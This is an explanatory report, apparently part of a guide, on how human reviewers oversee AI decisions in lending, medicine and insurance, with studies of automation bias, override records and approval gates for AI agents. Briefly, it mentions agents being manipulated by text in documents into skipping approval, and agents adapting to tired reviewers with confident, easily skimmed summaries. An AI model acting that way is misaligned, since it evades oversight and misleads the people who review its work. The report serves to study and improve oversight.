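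Independent physicians judged that the doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 cases and worsened it in about 13. The cases were artificial, and the doctors were new to the arrangement, so practice might improve the result. A second language model checked each of g-AMIE's replies for medical advice, but raters still found advice in 10 per cent of the consultations, and it had reached the patient before any doctor saw the case and could veto it.

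A reviewer at this stage can catch the misread income if she sees the form. But she can only rule on the cases that reach her. A doctor who reviews only recommended biopsies never sees the man with cancer whom the model scored at 6 per cent and so did not recommend for biopsy. A credit officer who reviews only refusals never sees the loans that the bank should not have made.

An appeal brings in information from the person affected. The refused applicant would spot the misread income at once if the bank's letter stated the figure. But people appeal only against decisions they know about and dislike. A borrower with a loan she cannot afford has little reason to complain at first, and the man the model wrongly cleared does not know about the error. An appeal also cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as a month spent in jail.

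Suspension is for faults that affect many cases. For example, 300 misread forms in a month suggest a fault in the scanning software, while a single one may be an accident. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions only, tells the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. Limiting the suspension matters because suspending the AI stops its correct outputs as well as its wrong ones. Staff must also reopen the decisions already made, and somebody must still know how to do the work by hand, a skill that fades when people rely on the system.

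### What the reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to choose the right action. She also needs self-control, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away, and fitting intentions, so that she wants to reduce the risk. They warn against "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does nothing or an objection form that nobody reads.

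Moreau, the credit officer in the loan example, had causal power but lacked epistemic access because her screen did not show the scanned form. Paying her by the number of files she closed would weaken her intentions too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should grant it.

Gaube and colleagues turn the first two conditions into five questions. Is the information available, can the overseer detect the warning signs in it, and does she interpret them correctly? Is she able to act, and is the action feasible in the circumstances? The questions apply to each layer of oversight, but the answers differ. For the bank, they might look like this:

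| Precondition | Real-time: credit officer | Systemic: model team | Compliance: compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Scanned form and range of the estimate on the first screen | Later repayments, overrides and corrected inputs | Logs, approved thresholds and complaints |
| Detection | Stated income and scanned income side by side | Alert when corrections become more frequent | Regular comparison of files with policy |
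| Interpretation | Knows that a range across the threshold leaves the case open | Can tell a faulty scanner from a change in applicants | Can tell a breach from a permitted exception |
| Capability | May approve the loan | May change or withdraw the model | May order a correction |
| Feasible intervention | Enough time before the letter goes out | Older model or manual process ready | Staff available to reopen past refusals |

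A strong answer in one column does not make up for a weak one in another. The model team could have excellent statistics on scanning errors while Moreau still had no way to see the error in front of her. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring process, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. This kind of finding is useful for planning, but neither they nor Sterz and colleagues tested whether reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors.

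### Dividing a reviewer's day

A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each if she takes no breaks. If only one case in ten comes to her, she has 24 minutes for each. Whether she catches more errors this way depends on which 20 cases she gets.

Suppose that 20 of the 200 outputs are wrong, and that her catch rate is 30 per cent at 2.4 minutes and 80 per cent at 24 minutes. (Both rates are invented.)

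| Cases sent to review | Minutes each | Wrong outputs among them | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2.4 | 20 | 6 |
| 20 at random | 24 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 20 chosen by a good selection rule | 24 | 12 | 9.6 |

Reviewing a random tenth of the cases is much worse than rushing through all of them, because 18 of the 20 errors never reach the reviewer. To do better than the rushed review, the selection rule must put more than 37.5 per cent of all errors (0.30 / 0.80) into her tenth of the cases.

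Cases can be selected for review by how uncertain the system is. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The system decides a loan alone if the set contains only "refuse", and the officer decides if it contains both "refuse" and "approve". This method would miss a confident mistake, such as an income of 251 where the form says 2,510. The errors it finds near the threshold often cost the bank little. Correcting Moreau's case saves the bank only 27 in expected cost, although it matters far more to the applicant.

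The bank could also choose which decisions to review according to their stakes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. By this standard, a court should send far more cases to review than a lender does, because a loan refusal is easier to reverse: the bank can grant the loan a week later.

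Certain warnings should trigger a review by themselves. Suppose an out-of-date blood test, a missing record and an unusual patient each add 0.3 to a risk score, and the software calls a doctor at 0.6. An out-of-date test alone would never trigger a call. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes mandatory checks that no good result elsewhere can offset. In a test on invented cases of AI-written code, a summed score with its example settings let through 56 of 63 actions it should have blocked. Lowering the score's threshold fixed this, so the weakness lies more in the settings than in scoring itself. On a fresh set of cases written by another company's model, the mandatory checks and the adjusted score each let through 35 of 79 faulty actions, because nobody had written a check for those faults.

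That result is a good reason to review some random cases as well. If four of the reviewer's 20 daily cases are drawn at random from those the rule would skip, she sees about 1,000 of them in a year, which is enough to estimate how many errors the rule misses. Selective review has a legal drawback in Britain, where the ICO's draft guidance treats the unreviewed cases as having no human involvement.

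Reviewers' own experience also favours checking selected cases over checking every one. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or judging borderline answers, and they asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI graded, and contact with other reviewers. The workshops recorded what participants felt but did not measure how many errors they caught.

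### Silence, reasons and second opinions

If a case is still in the queue at its deadline, Zabolotnii would have the system hold or stop the action, and never treat the reviewer's silence as approval. The system would also check the length of the queue before asking for a review, because a named reviewer who cannot respond in time offers no protection.

This rule works when doing nothing is safe. A payment can usually wait, but a defendant may stay in jail until someone reviews the case, and a patient with bleeding in the brain may die before then. For these decisions, the default outcome when nobody reviews the case is a value trade-off, and the people who approve the threshold should choose that default at the same time. A court that regards jail as the exception could release low-risk defendants automatically if no judge reviews their cases within a day.

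Organisations often ask reviewers to explain an override but not an agreement. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand. On a day with 2.4 minutes per case, a ten-minute report takes the time of four other cases. Asking for a reason in both cases removes this bias, but it can fill the record with stock phrases like Moreau's "short credit history". The bank would learn more if it asked her to type in the monthly income from the scanned form. The software could then compare her figure of 2,510 with the model's 2,150 and stop the refusal.

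If a manager can overrule the reviewer without leaving a record, the reviewer has a veto in name only. But a recorded second review can improve results. The reviewer in the first section corrected 40 errors and introduced 45. Suppose a colleague examines all 85 overrides, upholds 90 per cent of the good ones and reverses 60 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 36 corrections and 18 new errors, so a net loss of 5 becomes a net gain of 18. The colleague would still not see the 60 wrong outputs that the first reviewer accepted, so some accepted outputs should go to second review too. This would also keep reviewers from feeling that only disagreement attracts scrutiny.

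### When an agent takes many steps

An AI agent chooses its own steps to complete a task. A loan agent might read the application, collect bank statements, estimate income, query a credit agency, run the scoring model, write a letter and send it. If it misreads the income at the start, every later step can follow correctly from the wrong figure, and the officer who approves the letter sees a consistent file.

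Small error rates also add up. If each of 50 steps is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. Asking the officer to approve every step does not solve the problem, because at 20 files a day she has 24 minutes per file, or about 29 seconds per step.

Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which reviewers keep clicking "approve" but stop paying attention. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them, so reviewers take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. They support this with research on automation and on heavy users of AI, some of it based on self-reports. They did not run their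 own experiment on people who oversee agents.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This makes the task harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Agents may also adapt to their reviewers, which is more worrying. If developers count approvals as successes in training, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

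Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that mostly aim to focus reviewers' attention where it matters most. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the officer reviews one completed file instead of 50 fragments. The agent must still stop and ask before any irreversible step, because this review happens only after the steps are taken. Employers can plant known errors among the real cases, and give a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. They can also rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. The proposals draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them together.

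### Building approval into execution

Telling an agent to ask first is a weak safeguard, because the agent may ignore the instruction or be manipulated into skipping it by text in a document it reads. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore places the veto in ordinary program code outside the model. The model proposes an action, and the code authorises it, denies it or sends it for approval. If approval is needed, the code saves the agent's state and halts before anything happens in the outside world. Developers can test this by simulating an approval and a rejection and checking that the program responds correctly to each.

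*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* applies the same idea to whole decisions, such as a patient's appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Its design, Cognitive Core, divides the reasoning into separate operations, which include retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging the conclusion. A final operation assigns the case to one of four tiers. Decisions in the lower two tiers take effect, but people check a 10 per cent sample of those in the second tier. The program suspends cases in the upper two tiers. It can raise a case to a higher tier but never lower it.

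A suspended case waits for review, goes to a named reviewer, and is then approved, rejected or timed out. The program prevents a case from skipping a stage. The published list of stages allows a case to either resume or terminate after these outcomes, so a bank would have to make sure that a timed-out case never resumes.

One test case concerned treatment at two levels of a patient's spine, only one of which met the insurer's criteria. Cognitive Core correctly proposed approving one level, but after its own challenge step disputed that conclusion, it wrongly switched to approving both. A second challenge failed to settle the matter, so the program suspended the case for a person to review before the wrong answer could take effect.

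An approval can also go out of date. Suppose an officer approves a loan on Monday, and on Wednesday, before the bank pays, the applicant's employer goes bankrupt. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) tie each approval to the facts and rules behind it, cancel it if any of them changes, and check again just before the system acts. Zabolotnii has a similar rule. Both approaches depend on somebody recording the change, so an unreported bankruptcy would leave the approval in force.

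The evidence for Cognitive Core is thin. It comes from one author and 11 insurance appeals. According to the results table, the system decided 9 of them correctly, although the summary gives 10. It suspended both of its wrong decisions, but also 5 right ones, so a reviewer would still have had to read 7 of the 11 cases. The two systems it was compared with could not call a reviewer, so none of their errors could be flagged. A language model also helps to choose the tier. Zabolotnii would object, because a model that assigns a case to the lower tiers has in effect authorised the decision. No human reviewer took part in the test, so it shows that the program suspended its wrong decisions but not that a person would have corrected them.

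## Do clinicians overrule medical AI when it is wrong?

Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong AI outputs and counting how many they overrule. Doctors catch some of the errors but follow many others. It is harder to tell how many of these mistakes the AI caused, because doctors often misjudge the same cases as the model, even without seeing its output.

### A system that fails during use

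Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI system stops working (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). Their 48 volunteers were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians (licensed doctors who still work under supervision) and 11 more experienced doctors. Each volunteer classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each.

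The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96 per cent accuracy in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that they got steadily worse. The system was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

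The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants caught 58.3 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Random guessing would have caught about 50 per cent.

In the first block, the participants had the opposite problem: they overruled the system when it was right. The system alone got 90 per cent right, so the participants made its results worse. With only one wrong recommendation in ten, they must have overruled between about 10 and 21 per cent of the right ones, depending on how often they caught the wrong one.

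Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound first and could then change their answer, which is the remedy for anchoring described in the previous section. The remedy did not help, as participants who judged first scored 52.1 per cent in the last block and the others scored 64.6 per cent. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because results varied so much between individuals that a rough 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from −2 to 27 points.

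In that group, the accuracy of first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but once the system became unreliable, final answers were less accurate than first ones. Participants classified some sounds correctly, then changed their answers to match a wrong recommendation. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

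Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, although it had just been wrong ten times in a row. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed and the other 30 did not.

Schlicker and colleagues list several limits. The participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, without a patient to examine or other test results. They all completed the blocks in the same order, which may have affected the results, although the steady accuracy of their first answers suggests that tiredness alone was not the cause. The results don't show whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched pictures had more effect in the last block. A real fault might also be subtler or intermittent, and a busy doctor would have less attention to spare for it.

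*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes a similar case outside the laboratory. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to measure either figure.

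Sánchez also describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised their share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor reviewing one patient would have seen only a low score, so faults like these call for systemic oversight.

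### Planted errors in mammograms and written cases

In an earlier experiment, clinicians caught a much smaller share of the errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

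| Radiologists | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of 60 points among the inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised their accuracy in the first column. If these radiologists would have graded half the mammograms correctly by themselves, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about the same amount. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from wrong suggestions. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more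 than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers.

Experience helped in that experiment but did not remove the effect. It helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which, unlike that experiment, included readings without AI. The researchers looked at scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Thirty readings per group is too few to show that experts are immune, but the result suggests that a hospital should think carefully before giving the veto to its most junior staff.

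Doctors also follow advice from language models, which comes in sentences instead of grades. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

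Physicians with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those with faulty recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the altered cases.

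Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent did. The effect on those who read the faulty advice may therefore have been larger than the average effect across all participants. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse, so the trial does not show that the training was useless.

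A warning beside the advice seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

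The heart-sound participants had also seen a general accuracy figure, but it did not protect them from the AI's errors. The case-by-case rating therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement, though the trial tested the two cues only together. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, since different models can make the same mistakes.

### How many of the mistakes did the AI cause?

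A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have reached it without help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often this happens by showing physicians the AI's suggested diagnosis in some consultations and hiding it in others. When the AI was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) if they had seen the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40 per cent) if they had not.

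By comparison with the doctors who had no AI, the AI accounts for about 8 of the 29 mistakes, and the difference could still be due to chance. Doctors avoided the error 43 per cent of the time with the AI and 60 per cent of the time without it. If researchers measure a catch rate without a comparison group, they can't tell which mistakes the AI caused and which the doctors would have made anyway.

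The effect was larger in an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and contained an unusually large number of AI errors. The result matters for where a hospital puts its veto, because the AI's error was a missing mark, which gave readers no recommendation to reject.

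*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage whether physicians believed it came from AI or from a human expert. A hospital that has a second doctor check the first may therefore have the same problem if the second doctor sees the first one's conclusion.

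### When overruling makes things worse

When a system is accurate, wrongly overruling it can do more damage than failing to catch its errors.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports on 1,300 readings of ear images by clinicians. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches were correct. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Overall, 384 wrong first diagnoses became right after the clinicians saw the AI's output, and 46 right ones became wrong. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so the clinicians were not copying the AI when they changed it.

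Other studies had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners assessing a precancerous condition of the gullet disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16 per cent of decisions. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent on difficult written cases, compared with 74 per cent for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure whether the physicians with access failed to ask for the better answer, did not recognise it or did not believe it.

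Doctors and AI can do better together than doctors alone. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Sánchez suggests that this result differs from those in the written cases because a doctor can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a hospital should judge a veto partly by how easily the reviewer can check each output.

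Checking AI also requires skill, which may fade. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their centres adopted AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. If AI use does weaken skill, a hospital that tests its reviewers before introducing a system will overestimate how many errors they can catch a year later.

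### Evidence from working clinics

Simulated cases cannot show what clinicians do with real patients waiting. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They could press a button to send the patient's notes to GPT-4o, which returned advice on diagnosis and treatment. A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

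The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8 per cent) and rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115, partly adopted 42 and fully adopted 25. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

Clinicians do catch errors in practice, but the 48 cases (42 per cent) do not reliably measure how often, because someone who usually ignores the tool will avoid much of its harmful advice without recognising it as harmful. In 62 per cent of all the consultations, the clinicians changed nothing in their notes after reading the advice.

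Ignoring the tool also left some risks in place. The clinicians' first notes contained a safety concern in 547 consultations, and the advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in 118. In 362 consultations, they went ahead with a risky plan although the tool had given helpful guidance. They may have trusted the tool less because of its poor local knowledge. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level. It also read the abbreviation "FGC", for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

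Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58 per cent of the harmful advice and only 22 per cent of the beneficial advice, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. In an audit of the recommendations rated as major concerns, most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left that treatment in place would count as having followed harmful advice, whereas she could benefit from good advice only by changing something. The written record also does not show what she already planned to do before she consulted the AI.

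### Drug alerts and the opposite habit

Prescribing software offers a longer record of overrides from real practice. It warns doctors when a drug may interact with another, trigger an allergy or exceed a safe dose. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than models trained on data, but in both cases the doctor can accept the output or overrule it.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode 46 to 96 per cent of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then examined the patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent.

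A high override rate can reflect good judgement. In one intensive care study in the review, doctors overrode 97 per cent of alerts about patients' kidney function, and the judges considered 87.5 per cent of those overrides appropriate. The same doctors overrode only 2 per cent of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, and few of those overrides were appropriate. They evidently knew which alerts to take seriously. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 78 per cent of kidney alerts, but only 12 per cent of those overrides were appropriate. Each research team wrote its own criteria for appropriate overrides, and hospitals set up their alerts differently, so a rate from one hospital is a poor guide to the rate at another.

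Even a careful count of appropriate overrides leaves out half of what an auditor needs. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in US primary care practices, where doctors accepted 40 per cent of alerts. Of 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often, 68 per cent were appropriate. Suppose that those proportions held for 1,000 alerts. Doctors would override 600, correctly in 408 cases and wrongly in 192. The catch rate and the false-override rate would still depend on how many of the 400 accepted alerts were right, which nobody checked:

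| Accepted alerts that were right | Catch rate | False-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 408 of 408 (100%) | 192 of 592 (32%) |
| 200 of 400 | 408 of 608 (67%) | 192 of 392 (49%) |

To fill in the table, a hospital would have to review a sample of accepted alerts as well.

Some recorded reasons for overriding an alert help an auditor more than others. "Patient tolerated this before" is a fact that the software missed, and an auditor can look it up. "Benefit outweighs risk" means that the clinician accepts the facts but weighs them differently. The most common reason in Poly and colleagues' review was "will monitor", a promise the hospital could check by seeing whether anyone ordered the necessary blood test. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that doctors overrode 95 per cent of more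 than 4 million alerts, and that the record contained no reason for 37.7 per cent.

Inpatient doctors in those hospitals received more than three alerts for every drug they ordered. False alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors dismiss true alerts too, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Habitual overriding is the opposite of automation bias in that doctors reject the system's advice instead of accepting it, but in both cases they have stopped examining the individual patient's case. Poly and colleagues report that injuries from drugs increased after inappropriate overrides in all five studies that examined this outcome.

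### Insurers and the cost of care

Reviewers at hospitals and insurers face different incentives. A health insurer weighs the cost of care against the patient's need for it, and saves money when its reviewer denies care. In the United States, this matters especially in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide older people's public health coverage, largely for a fixed payment per member. The cost of each extra day a member spends in a nursing facility after leaving hospital comes out of that payment.

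The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that projects how long a patient will need care. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions and led the insurer to stop paying for necessary care too early, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Optum replies that qualified physicians make these decisions, "not AI", and that the tool only helps guide recovery planning.

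Under either account, a doctor could have signed every denial, so the signature doesn't show how freely the doctor could depart from the projection. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree. If it applied to the average over many patients, they could extend one stay by shortening another, but one patient's care would then depend on how long others stayed.

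In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that could answer the question, including policies on these claims since 2017, documents that analyse nH Predict, and pay and performance records for the medical directors and care coordinators. The pay records could show whether UnitedHealth rewarded staff for agreeing with the tool. The company must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, and those staff can testify about how they reached their decisions.

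The judge refused to order disclosure of the tool's source code and its underlying medical guidelines, so the families may be able to establish how people used the projections without learning exactly how the software produced them. The judge also noted a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. A rise of that size is a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to determine how many of the additional denials were wrong.

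Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that the court dismissed several claims in February 2025 but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The case will not depend directly on the tool's accuracy. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, filed in August 2026, the families argue that members overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for the claims review it had promised. On this theory, members paid for human review and lost something of value if they did not get it, even if a denial was medically correct. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The families say it is too late to add one.

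No court has yet decided who or what made the denials. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

### What a successful appeal proves

Appeal results don't show how many denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 200 patients appeal, and 160 of them win. Critics can correctly report that 80 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, and the insurer can correctly reply that 98.4 per cent of its denials stood. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody appealed the other 9,800 denials.

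We don't know how many of the 9,800 unappealed denials were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number is 7,840. If only patients with strong cases appealed, hardly any may have been wrong. An independent doctor could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of 300. If she found 30 wrong denials, the total would probably be between about 650 and 1,300.

A reversal does not always prove that the denial was a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent the appeal with records the first reviewer didn't have, or the insurer may have paid a small claim because fighting it would have cost more. Failed appeals are just as hard to interpret if the people who hear them work for the insurer or see the same incomplete file.

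A reversal on appeal also doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have predicted too short a stay, the medical director may have shortened a reasonable prediction, or the hospital may have left out a page of the patient's notes. Without a record of each step, nobody would know whether to correct the model, retrain the medical director or change how hospitals send files.

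## Do staff in banks overrule financial models well?

A credit officer can override a scoring model by lending to an applicant who scored below the cutoff, which US lenders call a low-side override, or by refusing one who scored above it, a high-side override. The bank eventually learns whether a borrower approved against the model repaid, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have, because it made no loan.

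Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) point out in *Machine + Man* that ordinary loan data rarely reveal good loans that somebody refused. This gap affects most research on lending. It also gives loan officers an incentive to refuse, because the figures will show their bad approvals but not their needless refusals.

### What override records can show

Bank capital rules required records of overrides long before the AI Act. The Basel framework, an international standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sets this requirement for banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must monitor cases in which staff override a model's rating, exclude a variable or alter an input. They must also identify who approves overrides and track the results separately. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation imposes similar duties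 and requires banks to analyse the results for each responsible person.

If Moreau had corrected the misread income from 2,150 to 2,510, a bank under these rules would have had to monitor the correction as an altered input. But the rules concern ratings, and an officer who leaves the risk at 0.118 and lends anyway departs from the lending policy without changing the rating. A bank that tracked only changed ratings would miss her decision.

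Suppose the bank in the loan example tracks both kinds of override. It receives 10,000 applications in a year and later counts the defaults:

| Model | Officer | Applications | Average predicted risk | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 8,000 | 4% | 320 (4%) |
| Refuse | Approve | 200 | 18% | 24 (12%) |
| Approve | Refuse | 300 | 4% | Unknown |
| Refuse | Refuse | 1,500 | 25% | Unknown |

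The 200 loans made against the model's advice defaulted three times as often as ordinary loans, but that comparison is unfair to the officers, who were choosing among applicants the model had rated as risky. The model predicted 36 defaults among these 200 loans and only 24 occurred, so the officers seem to have picked out the better risks. The loans still lost 32,000 overall, because the bank earned 500 on each of the 176 repaid loans and lost 5,000 on each default. The officers may have had useful information that the model lacked and still have approved too many loans.

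With only 200 loans, the true default rate could be from about 8 to 17 per cent. The model's forecast of 18 per cent lies just outside that range, while the bank's break-even rate of 9.1 per cent lies inside it. The evidence that the officers beat the forecast is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lost the bank money.

Even the stronger result could instead arise because the model overestimates the risk of all high-risk applicants. The bank can't check this against ordinary loans, since it makes none above the threshold. It could lend to a random sample of the 1,500 people whom both the model and the officer refused, but it would lose an average of 875 per loan if the model's estimates for them are right.

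The 300 applicants whom officers refused against the model's advice matter just as much. If 4 per cent of them would have defaulted, as the model predicted, the refusals cost the bank 84,000. If the officers had spotted real problems and 15 per cent would have defaulted, the refusals saved it 97,500. The records are consistent with both possibilities, so the bank can't tell from them whether the overrides as a whole did any good.

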